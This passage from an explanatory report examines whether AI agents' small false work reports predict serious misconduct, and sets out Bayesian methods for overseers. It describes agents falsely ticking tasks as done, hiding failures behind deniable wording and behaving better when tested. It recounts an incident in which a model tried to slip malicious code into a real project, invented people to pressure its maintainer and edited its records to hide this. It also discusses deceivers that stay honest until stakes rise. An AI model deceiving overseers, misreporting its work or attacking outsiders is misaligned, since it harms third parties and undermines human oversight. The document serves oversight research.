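In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the bad training and measured what followed, whereas an overseer sees a false report and has to guess what kind of training led to it. Suppose 60 models in 100 oversell because graders rewarded it, and two more oversell because of a broad flaw like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues produced. Even if every result above is correct, overselling would do little to help the overseer identify those two. The overseer needs to know how often agents with and without a record of small falsehoods go on to do something serious, and fine-tuning experiments don't measure that.

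Other researchers have looked for a shared cause inside the models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares agreeing with a user's mistaken claim with lying on instruction. For each behavior, it ranks a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much they contribute. In seven models, the two rankings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.93. Falsehoods with different motives therefore seem to use many of the same attention heads.

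*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found less overlap in how models represent different kinds of falsehood. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one kind of statement, such as empirical facts, worked well on others, such as logic or fiction. But they scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, on lies the model told in order to agree with a user. A single probe trained on every kind of statement worked on all of them, so there is a general signal for truth. However, strengthening that signal made the model's answers slightly worse, so it may have little influence on what the model says.

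These findings are compatible, since the same attention heads can carry different signals. Neither establishes a shared disposition to mislead, because a model has to represent what is true both to answer honestly and to lie.

### Whether dishonesty carries over between situations

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at games and at home. Children's behaviour on one kind of test correlated only weakly (about 0.23) with their behaviour on another, and they concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation. But Burton reanalysed the data in 1963, concentrating on the more reliable tests, and found a modest general tendency towards honesty.

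Both readings can be right. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.23, behaviour in one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. But a child's average over nine different situations would correlate at 0.41 with behaviour in a tenth, which explains about 17%. Adding more situations could not raise the correlation above 0.48. If agents were like those children, an overseer could better predict an agent's honesty on an unfamiliar task from a few reports on each of nine kinds of work than from hundreds of reports on one kind.

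Agents may well be less consistent than the children. After their model learned to cheat and sabotage, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in tests that looked like chats but stayed misaligned when working as an agent. An overseer who judged the model by its conversation would have had almost no warning of how it behaved when working on code.

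In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change of conditions can affect misconduct in seven open models. They tested three kinds of misconduct: falsifying a record, using a risky tool when a normal one was provided, and deliberately answering questions badly. In the record-keeping tasks, a model filled in documents such as tax filings and medical claims from facts it had been given. When the prompt also hinted at a way of reporting that didn't match the facts, the average rate of falsified records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%.

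An overseer who audited those models under ordinary conditions would have found about one bad record in eighty and called them honest. The models could still report accurately, and did so reliably when the hint was absent. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, they also used the risky tool more often when the normal tool had failed permanently than when it needed one retry. An overseer who logs a false report should therefore note whether the agent was stuck at the time and whether its instructions contained anything it could use as an excuse.

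Big swings like these don't by themselves disprove consistency. Hot weather makes everyone drink more, but the person who drinks the most on cool days may still drink the most on hot ones. The overseer needs to know whether an agent that misleads more than its peers in one setting also does so in another.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in six games in which each player publicly announced a move and could then privately make a different one. It measured how often the models told selfish lies, which raised the liar's own payoff and left the group worse off. In groups of four, GPT-5-mini told selfish lies at an average rate of 22%, tied with three other models for the highest, while Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate at 3%. In groups of five, GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate at 0% and Qwen3-30B had the highest at 27%. The ranking of all nine models roughly reversed between the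 two group sizes, with a rank correlation of about −0.6.

Behavior in individual games changed just as sharply. In four-player groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied selfishly in two of the six games. In five-player groups, it lied in neither of those two but did in three of the others. Adding a player changes when lying is advantageous, so much of this probably reflects incentives, and nine models are too few to support a precise figure. Still, it is hard to see a stable trait in results that change this much when one player is added.

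In a July 2025 research note, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether models' scores on early warning tests predicted scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal against their instructions, in more realistic scenarios. The scores predicted it poorly. But the tests measured abilities that a schemer would need, such as reasoning about its own situation. A false report is an actual instance of misleading someone, so it could predict scheming better than a capability score does, though Apollo's result doesn't show whether it does.

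### Whether it survives higher stakes

Qi and colleagues found no consistent evidence that an agent that fudges test summaries will become scrupulous when something important is at risk, or that it will tell bigger lies for a bigger prize. Some of their prompts changed only the stakes, for instance by adding an incentive, and the effects went in both directions. They cite similar results from an earlier study, *Instrumental Choices*, in which blocking the honest route to a goal raised misconduct by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had no comparable effect.

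If that pattern extends to serious misconduct, overseers can predict it better from whether the agent can finish its job legitimately than from the size of the potential harm. A payments agent may be fairly safe even with large sums if its procedure works, but may be unsafe with small sums if the procedure keeps failing.

Whether the agent reasons before answering may also matter. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that doing so made several open models more honest in moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside. An overseer who reduces reasoning to save money might therefore make the agent less truthful, which would be a reason to repeat an audit after changing that setting. However, the dilemmas were narrow, and the result may not apply to an agent partway through a long task, which has more to consider.

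People sometimes go from small lies to larger ones. Garrett and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers to advise a partner on how much money a jar of pennies held. When exaggerating benefited the volunteer at the partner's expense, the exaggerations grew over the session. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as the volunteers got used to lying, and larger drops in its response were followed by larger lies. But the volunteers told the same kind of lie throughout, for small sums, and the experiment didn't test whether someone who exaggerates about pennies becomes more likely to commit fraud.

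An agent can't get used to lying across sessions in that way, because each instance doesn't remember the last one. Training could have a similar effect if it kept rewarding slightly bolder falsehoods. Something like escalation can also happen within one long session, and investigators found signs of it in the most serious relevant incident of 2026.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on breaking into simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

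In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so.

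In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the attack to find out why it happened. The agent's software periodically summarised the agent's work so far. They took the summary from just before the attack, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let copies of the agent continue from there with simulated tools. They asked other copies directly whether the attack was in scope and whom it would harm.

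When the researchers added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with 16 added facts. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, out of seven in total, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

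Mythos 5 answered direct questions accurately, then took the action it had just described as harmful. Its honesty in one setting predicted very little about its conduct in the other, so an overseer who relied on interviews would have trusted it too much.

The agent's reasoning is the best evidence for a link with everyday overselling. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. It also became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

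Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the agent that deleted a failing test and reasoned that most of the core functionality was intact may have been doing the same thing on a small scale. Both would be disposed to accept whatever conclusion lets the job go ahead. An agent could have this disposition without being hostile towards its overseer.

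That disposition turns into serious misconduct when an agent has no legitimate way to complete its task but does have a harmful one, which is roughly what happened here. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt doesn't fully excuse the agent, which also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

To test whether the attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack an outsider in a similar way. They also examined the reasoning of agents that did not attack.

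| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
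| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so its rate could rise as soon as an attack became easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, but this is less reassuring because the newer Claude models also often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

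Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models in the table also took Smyth and colleagues' file-review test. Opus 5 misled its reader in over a third of its file-review runs and attacked in 1% of its runs in the table. The GPT-5.6 models misled their readers in most of their incomplete file reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 7% of its runs in the table. This order fits a link between small and serious misconduct, but models from two developers can't establish a trend, and one misreporting rate is a share of runs while the other is a share of incomplete reviews. The comparison does show that an agent can often mislead people about its work but very rarely attempt an attack, even when one is available.

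Cybersecurity challenges are an unusual setting because the task is to break into systems, but serious misconduct also occurs elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents in other test scenarios.

### How developers reason about misconduct they haven't seen

An AI developer faces the overseer's problem on a larger scale. It knows about some misbehaviour and has to estimate the amount of worse behaviour it has missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, classifies misalignment as known or unknown, and as pervasive (appearing across a wide range of situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in particular ones).

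Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, because the problems it had seen looked like misguided attempts to do a task well. It called undetected misalignment that was both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". To go undetected, a model that was dangerous almost everywhere would have had to behave well through an enormous amount of testing and use. Context-dependent misalignment is easier to miss, because testers may never create the situation that triggers it. For this kind, Anthropic claimed only that the expected harm was low.

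The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent flaws also applies to minor dishonesty. If an agent's false reports came from a severe and pervasive flaw, an overseer who kept auditing should soon find worse things than tasks falsely ticked as done. Hundreds of audits that turn up only small overclaims are therefore decent evidence against such a flaw, but poor evidence against a context-dependent one. For example, ordinary audits of Mythos 5's coding reports might never have included a case with a blocked task, an open internet connection and a stranger's software project.

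Much of Anthropic's case also depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without detection. If that is wrong, finding no serious misconduct is much less reassuring. An agent that ticks off a step it didn't do, when anyone who opens the log can see that, has shown that it will mislead people and that it does so clumsily. Its clumsiness is some reason to doubt that it could hide anything larger. But overseers catch mostly the clumsy lies, so they will tend to underestimate how well their agents can conceal things.

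Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low in its previous report to low in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assessment covered the period to 15 July, ten days before Mythos 5's misconduct began at UK AISI, and Anthropic hadn't reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the report.

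Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

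The same reasoning applies to a single agent. A record of good behaviour is weak reassurance if the agent never had the chance to do anything terrible, but a firm limit on what it can do works regardless of its dispositions. Limits on capability weaken as models improve, but an overseer can keep restricting the agent's permissions.

A search of past records can miss serious misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Each time, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a batch that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and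 found nothing else as severe.

More than a third of work reports contained false claims, but only four serious incidents were found in 481 million transcripts. Very few of those transcripts gave the model a real opportunity to do serious harm, so the comparison doesn't show that small lies almost never lead to it. When UK AISI provided such an opportunity, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs. The rate of serious misconduct seems to depend far more on opportunity than on anything an overseer could learn from a list of falsely ticked items.

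Developers' own tests can't fill the gap yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies report.

An overseer can test for serious misconduct more directly than by counting overclaims. To learn how an agent would treat payment credentials, the overseer could give it fake ones in an isolated copy of the system, assign a task whose approved route fails, and see whether the agent stops and reports the failure. A few dozen such trials would probably reveal more about that risk than another fifty audits of test summaries. A bad result would be strong grounds for withholding the real credentials, but a good result would be weaker evidence because the agent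 may have recognised the test.

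## Calculating how far the evidence should move the overseer

In the worked case, the overseer needs separate calculations for the rate of false reports, which the audit measured directly, and the risk of serious misconduct, which the overseer has to infer. An overseer who merges the two calculations will probably worry too much about the payment credentials or too little about the reports.

### The rate of false reports

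Suppose every report has the same chance, θ, of containing a false claim of completion. The overseer doesn't know θ, but the assumed rate of 5% for comparable agents gives it some idea. A beta distribution turns that idea into a curve over all the values θ could take. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and its height at each value of θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of the curve is a ÷ (a + b). With a = 1 and b = 19, written Beta(1,19), the mean is 5%. This starting curve, called the prior, is quite spread out, with 95% of it between 0.1% and 17.6%. An overseer who holds it expects a fairly honest agent but wouldn't be very surprised if it misreported one job in eight.

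If the true rate is θ, the probability of six false reports and 44 true ones is proportional to θ⁶ × (1 − θ)⁴⁴. Under Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the prior by this probability. The prior has the same form, so the exponents add, and the new curve is Beta(1 + 6, 19 + 44), or Beta(7, 63). Its mean is 7 ÷ 70, or 10%. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model.

The overseer's best estimate has doubled but is still below the sample's 12% because the prior still has some weight. The 95% interval runs from 4.2% to 18.0%. Its upper end has hardly moved, so the audit has mainly ruled out very low rates. The probability that the agent is worse than the 5% average has risen from 38% to 94%. The overseer should expect about 35 false claims among the 350 unaudited reports, compared with 42 if it used the sample rate alone.

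Each false report adds 1 to a and each true one adds 1 to b, so a Beta(1,19) prior carries the same weight as 20 earlier reports, one of them false. An overseer with little relevant experience should choose smaller values of a and b, and one that has audited many near-identical agents can choose larger ones.

| Prior | Mean before the audit | Weight in reports | Mean after 6 false in 50 | 95% interval |
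|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 2 | 13.5% | 5.7% to 23.9% |
| Beta(0.2,3.8) | 5% | 4 | 11.5% | 4.5% to 21.1% |
| Beta(1,19) | 5% | 20 | 10.0% | 4.2% to 18.0% |
| Beta(10,190) | 5% | 200 | 6.4% | 3.7% to 9.7% |
| Beta(2.4,17.6) | 12% | 20 | 12.0% | 5.5% to 20.5% |

With a prior worth 200 reports, the overseer attributes most of the excess to chance. That is reasonable only if comparable agents barely differ, and measured rates vary so much between models that such a strong prior is hard to defend for an unfamiliar agent. The last row matters more in practice. If comparable agents misreport 12% of the time, which the crude estimate from real sessions made plausible, then six misreports in fifty reports do not change the estimate.

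The textbook formula for a margin of error, which many people would use instead of starting from a prior, gives 12% plus or minus 9 points here. That is tolerable, but the formula fails badly when the observed rate is near zero. An agent with no false reports in 50 gets an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. Starting from Beta(1,19), the same record gives a mean of 1.4% and an interval that reaches up to 5.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the textbook formula on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. They recommend either the beta calculation or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the formula that most statistical software includes.

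### The probability of serious misconduct

Odds are the easiest way to reason from the overclaims to serious misconduct. Suppose that one agent in a hundred like this one would commit serious misconduct if it had a real opportunity. The odds are then 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a dangerous agent would produce the record in front of the overseer, divided by the probability that a harmless agent would produce the same record, and the update is a single multiplication:

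new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If dangerous agents are twice as likely as harmless ones to have a record of repeated minor dishonesty, the odds that the agent is dangerous rise from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2% (2 ÷ 101). If they are ten times as likely, the odds rise to 10:99, or about 9%. Whether either risk is tolerable depends on how much harm the agent could do with its permissions.

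Both the prior and the ratio are assumptions. An overseer who starts at 5% instead of 1% reaches 9.5% with a ratio of only 2, so a disagreement about the prior can matter as much as a disagreement about the evidence. Nobody has measured the ratio directly. To do so, researchers would have to audit the routine reports of many agents, give each one a convincing opportunity for serious misconduct, and compare the records of those that took it with those that didn't. Qi and colleagues came fairly close, since they tested the same seven models on falsifying records and on using a risky tool. But they compared how each behaviour responded to changes in conditions. They didn't compare whether the models that falsified more also took more risks, and seven models would be too few to settle that question.

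The overseer can still put a ceiling on the ratio. Even if every dangerous agent would produce the record, the ratio would be 1 divided by the share of harmless agents that would also produce it. If harmless agents' misreporting rates follow a Beta(1,19) distribution, about 13% of these agents would have six or more false reports in a sample of 50. The ratio would then be at most about 7.5, and the probability of serious misconduct would be at most about 7%. If harmless agents all misreport 12% of the time, 56% of them would have six or more, so the ratio couldn't exceed 1.8 and the probability would stay below 2%.

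On these numbers, no count of overclaims can justify a ratio of 10. A ratio that high requires behavior that fewer than one in ten harmless agents would ever show. A single instance of reasoning text in which the agent plans to alter its own log would probably qualify.

A ratio between 1 and 2 seems about right for the overclaims alone, because experiments have shown that a shared cause is possible but not that it is common. This is a judgement, and someone who thinks most overselling comes from a general indifference to the truth could defend a ratio of 4 or 5.

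### Counting one cause six times

An overseer who accepts a ratio of 2 for one overclaim may be tempted to apply it six times. Doing so would multiply the odds by 64 (2 to the sixth power), bringing them to 64 to 99 and the probability of serious misconduct to 39%. That would be enough to take almost any agent off sensitive work.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if one overclaim makes the next no more likely, both among dangerous agents and among harmless ones. Suppose training taught some agents to mark anything they can't verify as done, and that 60% of dangerous agents and 30% of harmless ones have this habit. Agents with the habit produce about six overclaims in 50 reports, and agents without it produce almost none. The first overclaim reveals the habit, which is twice as common among dangerous agents, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The other five reveal the same habit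 and add no further evidence, so the probability of serious misconduct stays at about 2%. If the six incidents came from two unrelated causes, each with a ratio of 2, the probability would be about 4%.

More audits of the same kind don't help. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for data that people and AI systems label together, proves this for a similar problem. A label can pass inspection because it is correct or because a shared bias makes a wrong label look correct. If the two explanations predict every possible result equally well, further inspections eliminate all the other explanations but never change the odds between these two. Likewise, if harmless and dangerous agents with the ticking habit write identical reports, 5,000 audits will leave the overseer's estimate at 2%, just as 50 did. The overseer has to look at something the two kinds of agent would do differently, such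 as how they treat decoy credentials.

The 39% figure also leaves out the 44 true reports, which would be a mistake even if the six incidents were unconnected. Suppose dangerous agents misreport 10% of the time and harmless ones 5%. Each false report then has a ratio of 2, but each true report has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and 44 of those multiply to 0.093. The whole record has a ratio of about 5.9, which puts the probability of serious misconduct just under 6%.

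To find out whether incidents share a cause, the overseer should compare what came before them in the logs. Six overclaims that each followed a test run with truncated output probably share a cause and should count as one incident. A better check is to give the agent the full output and rerun the same tasks. If the false reports disappear, the truncation explained all six, but if two persist, those two have another cause.

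A shared cause affects the estimate of routine reliability differently. If the ticking habit makes one report in eight false, it will keep doing so until somebody fixes it, so all six false reports count towards the rate. They count for less if false reports tend to come in clusters rather than evenly. Suppose the 50 reports came from ten long sessions, five from each, and that an agent which misreports once in a session is much more likely to do it again in that session. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per session and ρ is the correlation between reports in the same session. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 50 reports carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, two of them false. The estimate is then 8.2%, with a wider interval than before.

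This correction is rough. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters still gave poor intervals when data were scarce. Their alternative is a two-layer model in which each cluster has its own rate and those rates vary around a common average. Fitting it requires some software, but it is probably worthwhile for an overseer that audits every month.

### Which records to combine

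The overseer should add together the reports of all copies of one configuration. If the 50 audited reports came from 50 different copies, the record is still six in 50. Serious misconduct by one copy is evidence about all of them, and the same act by ten more copies in the same situation adds little further evidence. But if a copy had something in its context that the others lacked, such as a web page containing malicious instructions, its behaviour is evidence of how the others would respond to that page, but not of how they behave without it.

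Combining different tasks is riskier. Suppose 40 of the audited reports were for bug fixes and one of those was false, while 10 were for large file reviews and five of those were false. The total is still six in 50, but starting from Beta(1,19) for each task, the estimated rate of false reports is 3.3% for bug fixes and 20% for file reviews. An overseer who used the pooled estimate of 10% for both would check the bug fixes too much and the reviews far too little.

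Gaps of this size do occur, and they can depend on conditions that aren't clear from a task's name. In Qi and colleagues' cybersecurity scenario, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the normal tool needed one retry. When the normal tool failed permanently, the model used the risky one in 42 of 102 runs, each time after seeing the failure. Averaging the two conditions would give a rate of about 20%, which matches neither. Three other models often went straight to the risky tool without trying the normal one, so a rule that explained DeepSeek's behaviour would have been wrong about theirs.

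A clean record on brief tasks is also weak evidence that an agent will be honest on a week-long project. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulated long sequences of tasks in which one model did the work, another supervised it, and an independent auditor looked for deception. The 11 leading models tested differed in how much they deceived, and some deception emerged only over long interactions, so short benchmarks would have missed it.

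Treating every task as unrelated wastes information, however, because an agent that pads its file reviews is at least somewhat more likely to pad its security audits. The two-layer model therefore pulls each task's estimate towards the average, strongly for tasks with few reports and weakly for tasks with many. The pull is weaker for every task if the tasks differ a lot. An overseer without the software can approximate the model by using results from other tasks to set the prior for a new one, but counting them as perhaps 10 or 20 reports instead of their full number.

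The same method works for new versions of an agent. Suppose the developer updates the agent, and the next random audit of 50 reports finds one false. If the overseer ignores the old version's record, the estimate is 2.9%. If it counts that record in full, the estimate is 6.7%. Counting each old report as half a report gives 5.3%. No formula gives the right discount, but a change in the agent's behavior is a better guide than the developer's version number. A model can also change in ways nobody planned. Hu and colleagues found that a model could become significantly less honest even when only a small proportion of the users it interacted with were biased. If a developer keeps training an agent on user feedback, the overseer may therefore need to start a fresh record even without an announced update.

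The case for carrying evidence from one version of an agent to the next is stronger when the misconduct is serious, because missing a disposition that remains is much worse than suspecting one that is gone. If an earlier version tried to alter a log, for example, the overseer should keep that finding on file until a direct test of the new version gives it reason to think the disposition is gone.

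### A deceiver that waits

All the ratios so far have been above 1, on the assumption that dangerous agents tell small lies at least as often as harmless ones. Economists have a well-known reason to doubt this assumption.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an informant with uncertain motives. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge only from what the informant has done so far. An enemy that lies about something trivial gains little and loses the listener's trust, so it does better to give accurate information while the stakes are low and lie when a decision is important enough.

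*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a small game with the same logic. A board fills a post five times in a row. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to it each time. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy, and the board thinks there is one chance in three that he shares its aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it hires the abler one, who follows the board's policy for the first three terms whatever his aims are. If he doesn't share the board's aims, he follows its policy with a probability of one half in the fourth term and always follows the opposite policy in the fifth.

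After three perfect terms, the board still puts the chance that he shares its aims at one in three, because an impostor would have behaved just as well. The likelihood ratio for each of those terms is exactly 1. A fourth good term raises the chance to one in two, because half the impostors would have given themselves away by then. Even after four good terms, the board has only an even chance of avoiding betrayal in the term when an impostor is certain to betray it.

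People fall for lies that follow a run of honesty on minor matters. In Ettinger and Jehiel's (2021) *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, volunteers sent messages over repeated rounds, one of which mattered far more than the rest. Roughly a quarter of the time, senders who wanted to mislead told the truth until that round and then lied. This tactic earned more than the others they used, and most receivers who had seen no lie took no extra care in the important round.

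A simple calculation reproduces the receivers' mistake. Suppose one sender in five is always honest, and a receiver assumes that the rest lie at random half the time. Each true message then doubles the odds that the sender is honest, so four in a row raise the probability from 20% to 80%. But if the dishonest senders all tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth message, the first four messages don't help the receiver tell them from honest senders, and the probability should stay at 20%.

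Applied to an agent, Sobel's argument implies only that a patient deceiver would have avoided the six small overclaims. Suppose 10% of strategic deceivers would produce such a record, compared with 30% of harmless agents. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds that the agent is a strategic deceiver fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 297, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The overclaims make the agent's next report less credible, but they also make it less likely that the agent is biding its time.

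It would be a mistake to relax much on that account, because a dangerous agent may instead be careless or impulsive, misleading people whenever it is convenient, in small matters and large. If 90% of such agents would produce the record, the likelihood ratio for them is 3, and a 1% prior becomes 2.9%. If an overseer doesn't know which kind to expect and splits the 1% equally between them, the probability of a strategic deceiver falls from 0.5% to 0.17%, that of a careless one rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the total rises from 1% to about 1.7%. With these figures, the record lowers the overall probability of serious misconduct only if more than three quarters of dangerous agents are strategic.

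The known incidents look more like careless misconduct than the patient kind. Claude Mythos 5 justified an attack to itself while trying to finish a task, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had kept up a long period of good behaviour to appear trustworthy. But careless misconduct is easier to discover, so the known cases can't show how rare patient misconduct is. A strategic agent also doesn't need to remember its past behaviour. An agent that behaves well by default and defects only when it recognises a large enough opportunity would produce the same clean record.

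Later models add complications to Sobel's that mostly move the ratio back towards 1. In Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), the informant's own information is unreliable, so a false statement might be an honest error. An opportunist can then mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. AI agents also make many honest errors, so a deceptive agent would best avoid detection by making about as many false reports as the others.

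Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an informant with good motives may also lie. The adviser in his model shares the listener's aims but fears that an honest recommendation will make her look biased, and that the listener will then discount her advice on later questions. If she cares enough about those later questions, she gives the answer that sounds unbiased, whatever she knows. An agent under heavy suspicion might similarly conceal a test failure it didn't cause, because failures make agents look bad. If harmless agents do this often, a small lie is weaker evidence that a particular agent is harmful.

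A clean record can still be informative, though. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the party with uncertain motives makes the decisions, which is closer to the position of an agent with delegated authority. Stakes start small and grow, and at each step they are just large enough that a biased decision-maker is indifferent between behaving well and taking what it wants. Biased decision-makers sometimes give in, so each step a decision-maker passes is evidence in its favour. Good conduct is informative to the extent that a bad agent would have been tempted to misbehave. Four hundred accurate reports about documentation are very little evidence of what an agent would do with customer records, because no deceiver would have wanted to lie about the documentation.

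### Which reports the overseer gets to see

Every calculation above assumes that the audited reports are a fair sample and that the audit finds every false claim in them. If the overseer had instead picked the 50 most suspicious reports out of 400 and found the same six false claims, it couldn't work out the true rate from the count alone. The rate would be 1.5% (6 in 400) if the overseer's suspicions had caught every false report, but around 12% if they were no better than chance.

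The overseer can fix this and still use targeted checks, as long as it records how it chose each report. Say a detector flags 60 of the 400 reports, and a person checks all 60 and finds 15 false. The person also checks a random 34 of the 340 unflagged reports and finds one false. Each of those 34 represents ten unflagged reports, so the one false report counts as ten. The estimated total is 25 false reports in 400, or 6.25%. Pooling the checks without weights would have given 16 in 94, or 17%. The method's weakness is that each false report found in the random sample adds ten to the estimated total, so the sample should be as large as the budget allows.

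Lies that an audit can't detect are harder to correct for because they aren't a random subset of all lies. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran a repeated game in which the other party could later expose some lies but not others. When players had a reputation to protect, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones, without becoming much more honest overall. An agent could make the same change if its developer trained it on audit results, replacing "All tests pass" with "the implementation should now handle these cases", which an overseer can't disprove from the logs. An overseer who saw false completion claims fall from 12% to 4% after a crackdown should therefore check whether vague claims had become more common.

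Agents can behave differently when they know they are being checked. When Qi and colleagues told models that the task was an evaluation, the average share of falsified records fell from 32.4% to 25.4% in one set of tests, though the effect varied a lot between repeats. Announced audits may therefore somewhat underestimate the rate for the rest of the month. The distortion is worse for serious misconduct. A strategic deceiver would pass nearly every audit it recognised, and many harmless but sloppy agents wouldn't, so a spotless result in a recognisable audit could even be slight evidence that the agent is a strategic deceiver.

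Selection can also happen before an audit begins, when the overseer chooses which agent to investigate. Suppose an organisation runs 20 agents, each with a true false-report rate of 5%, and audits 50 reports from each. Any one agent has about a 4% chance of six or more false reports, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 54%. An overseer who then singles out the worst agent would more often than not be investigating a chance result. A prior based on how much the agents really differ corrects for this by pulling the estimate for the worst agent towards the average. Without that correction, the overseer may punish the agent with the worst record and conclude that the punishment worked, when the record would usually have improved the following month anyway.

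## How human overseers misjudge agents after errors and lies

Most overseers who catch a false report will go by how the incident feels rather than do a beta-binomial calculation. Psychologists have studied how people's confidence in a machine changes after it fails for more than thirty years, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people give up on a good machine after seeing it make mistakes, while in others they adjust their confidence too little.

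### Losing confidence after a visible error

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated plant where they could control a process manually or leave it to automation. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to its other functions, but not to an independent component. Overseers probably see an AI agent as a single component, so a false claim about tests may well make them doubt the agent's file lists too.

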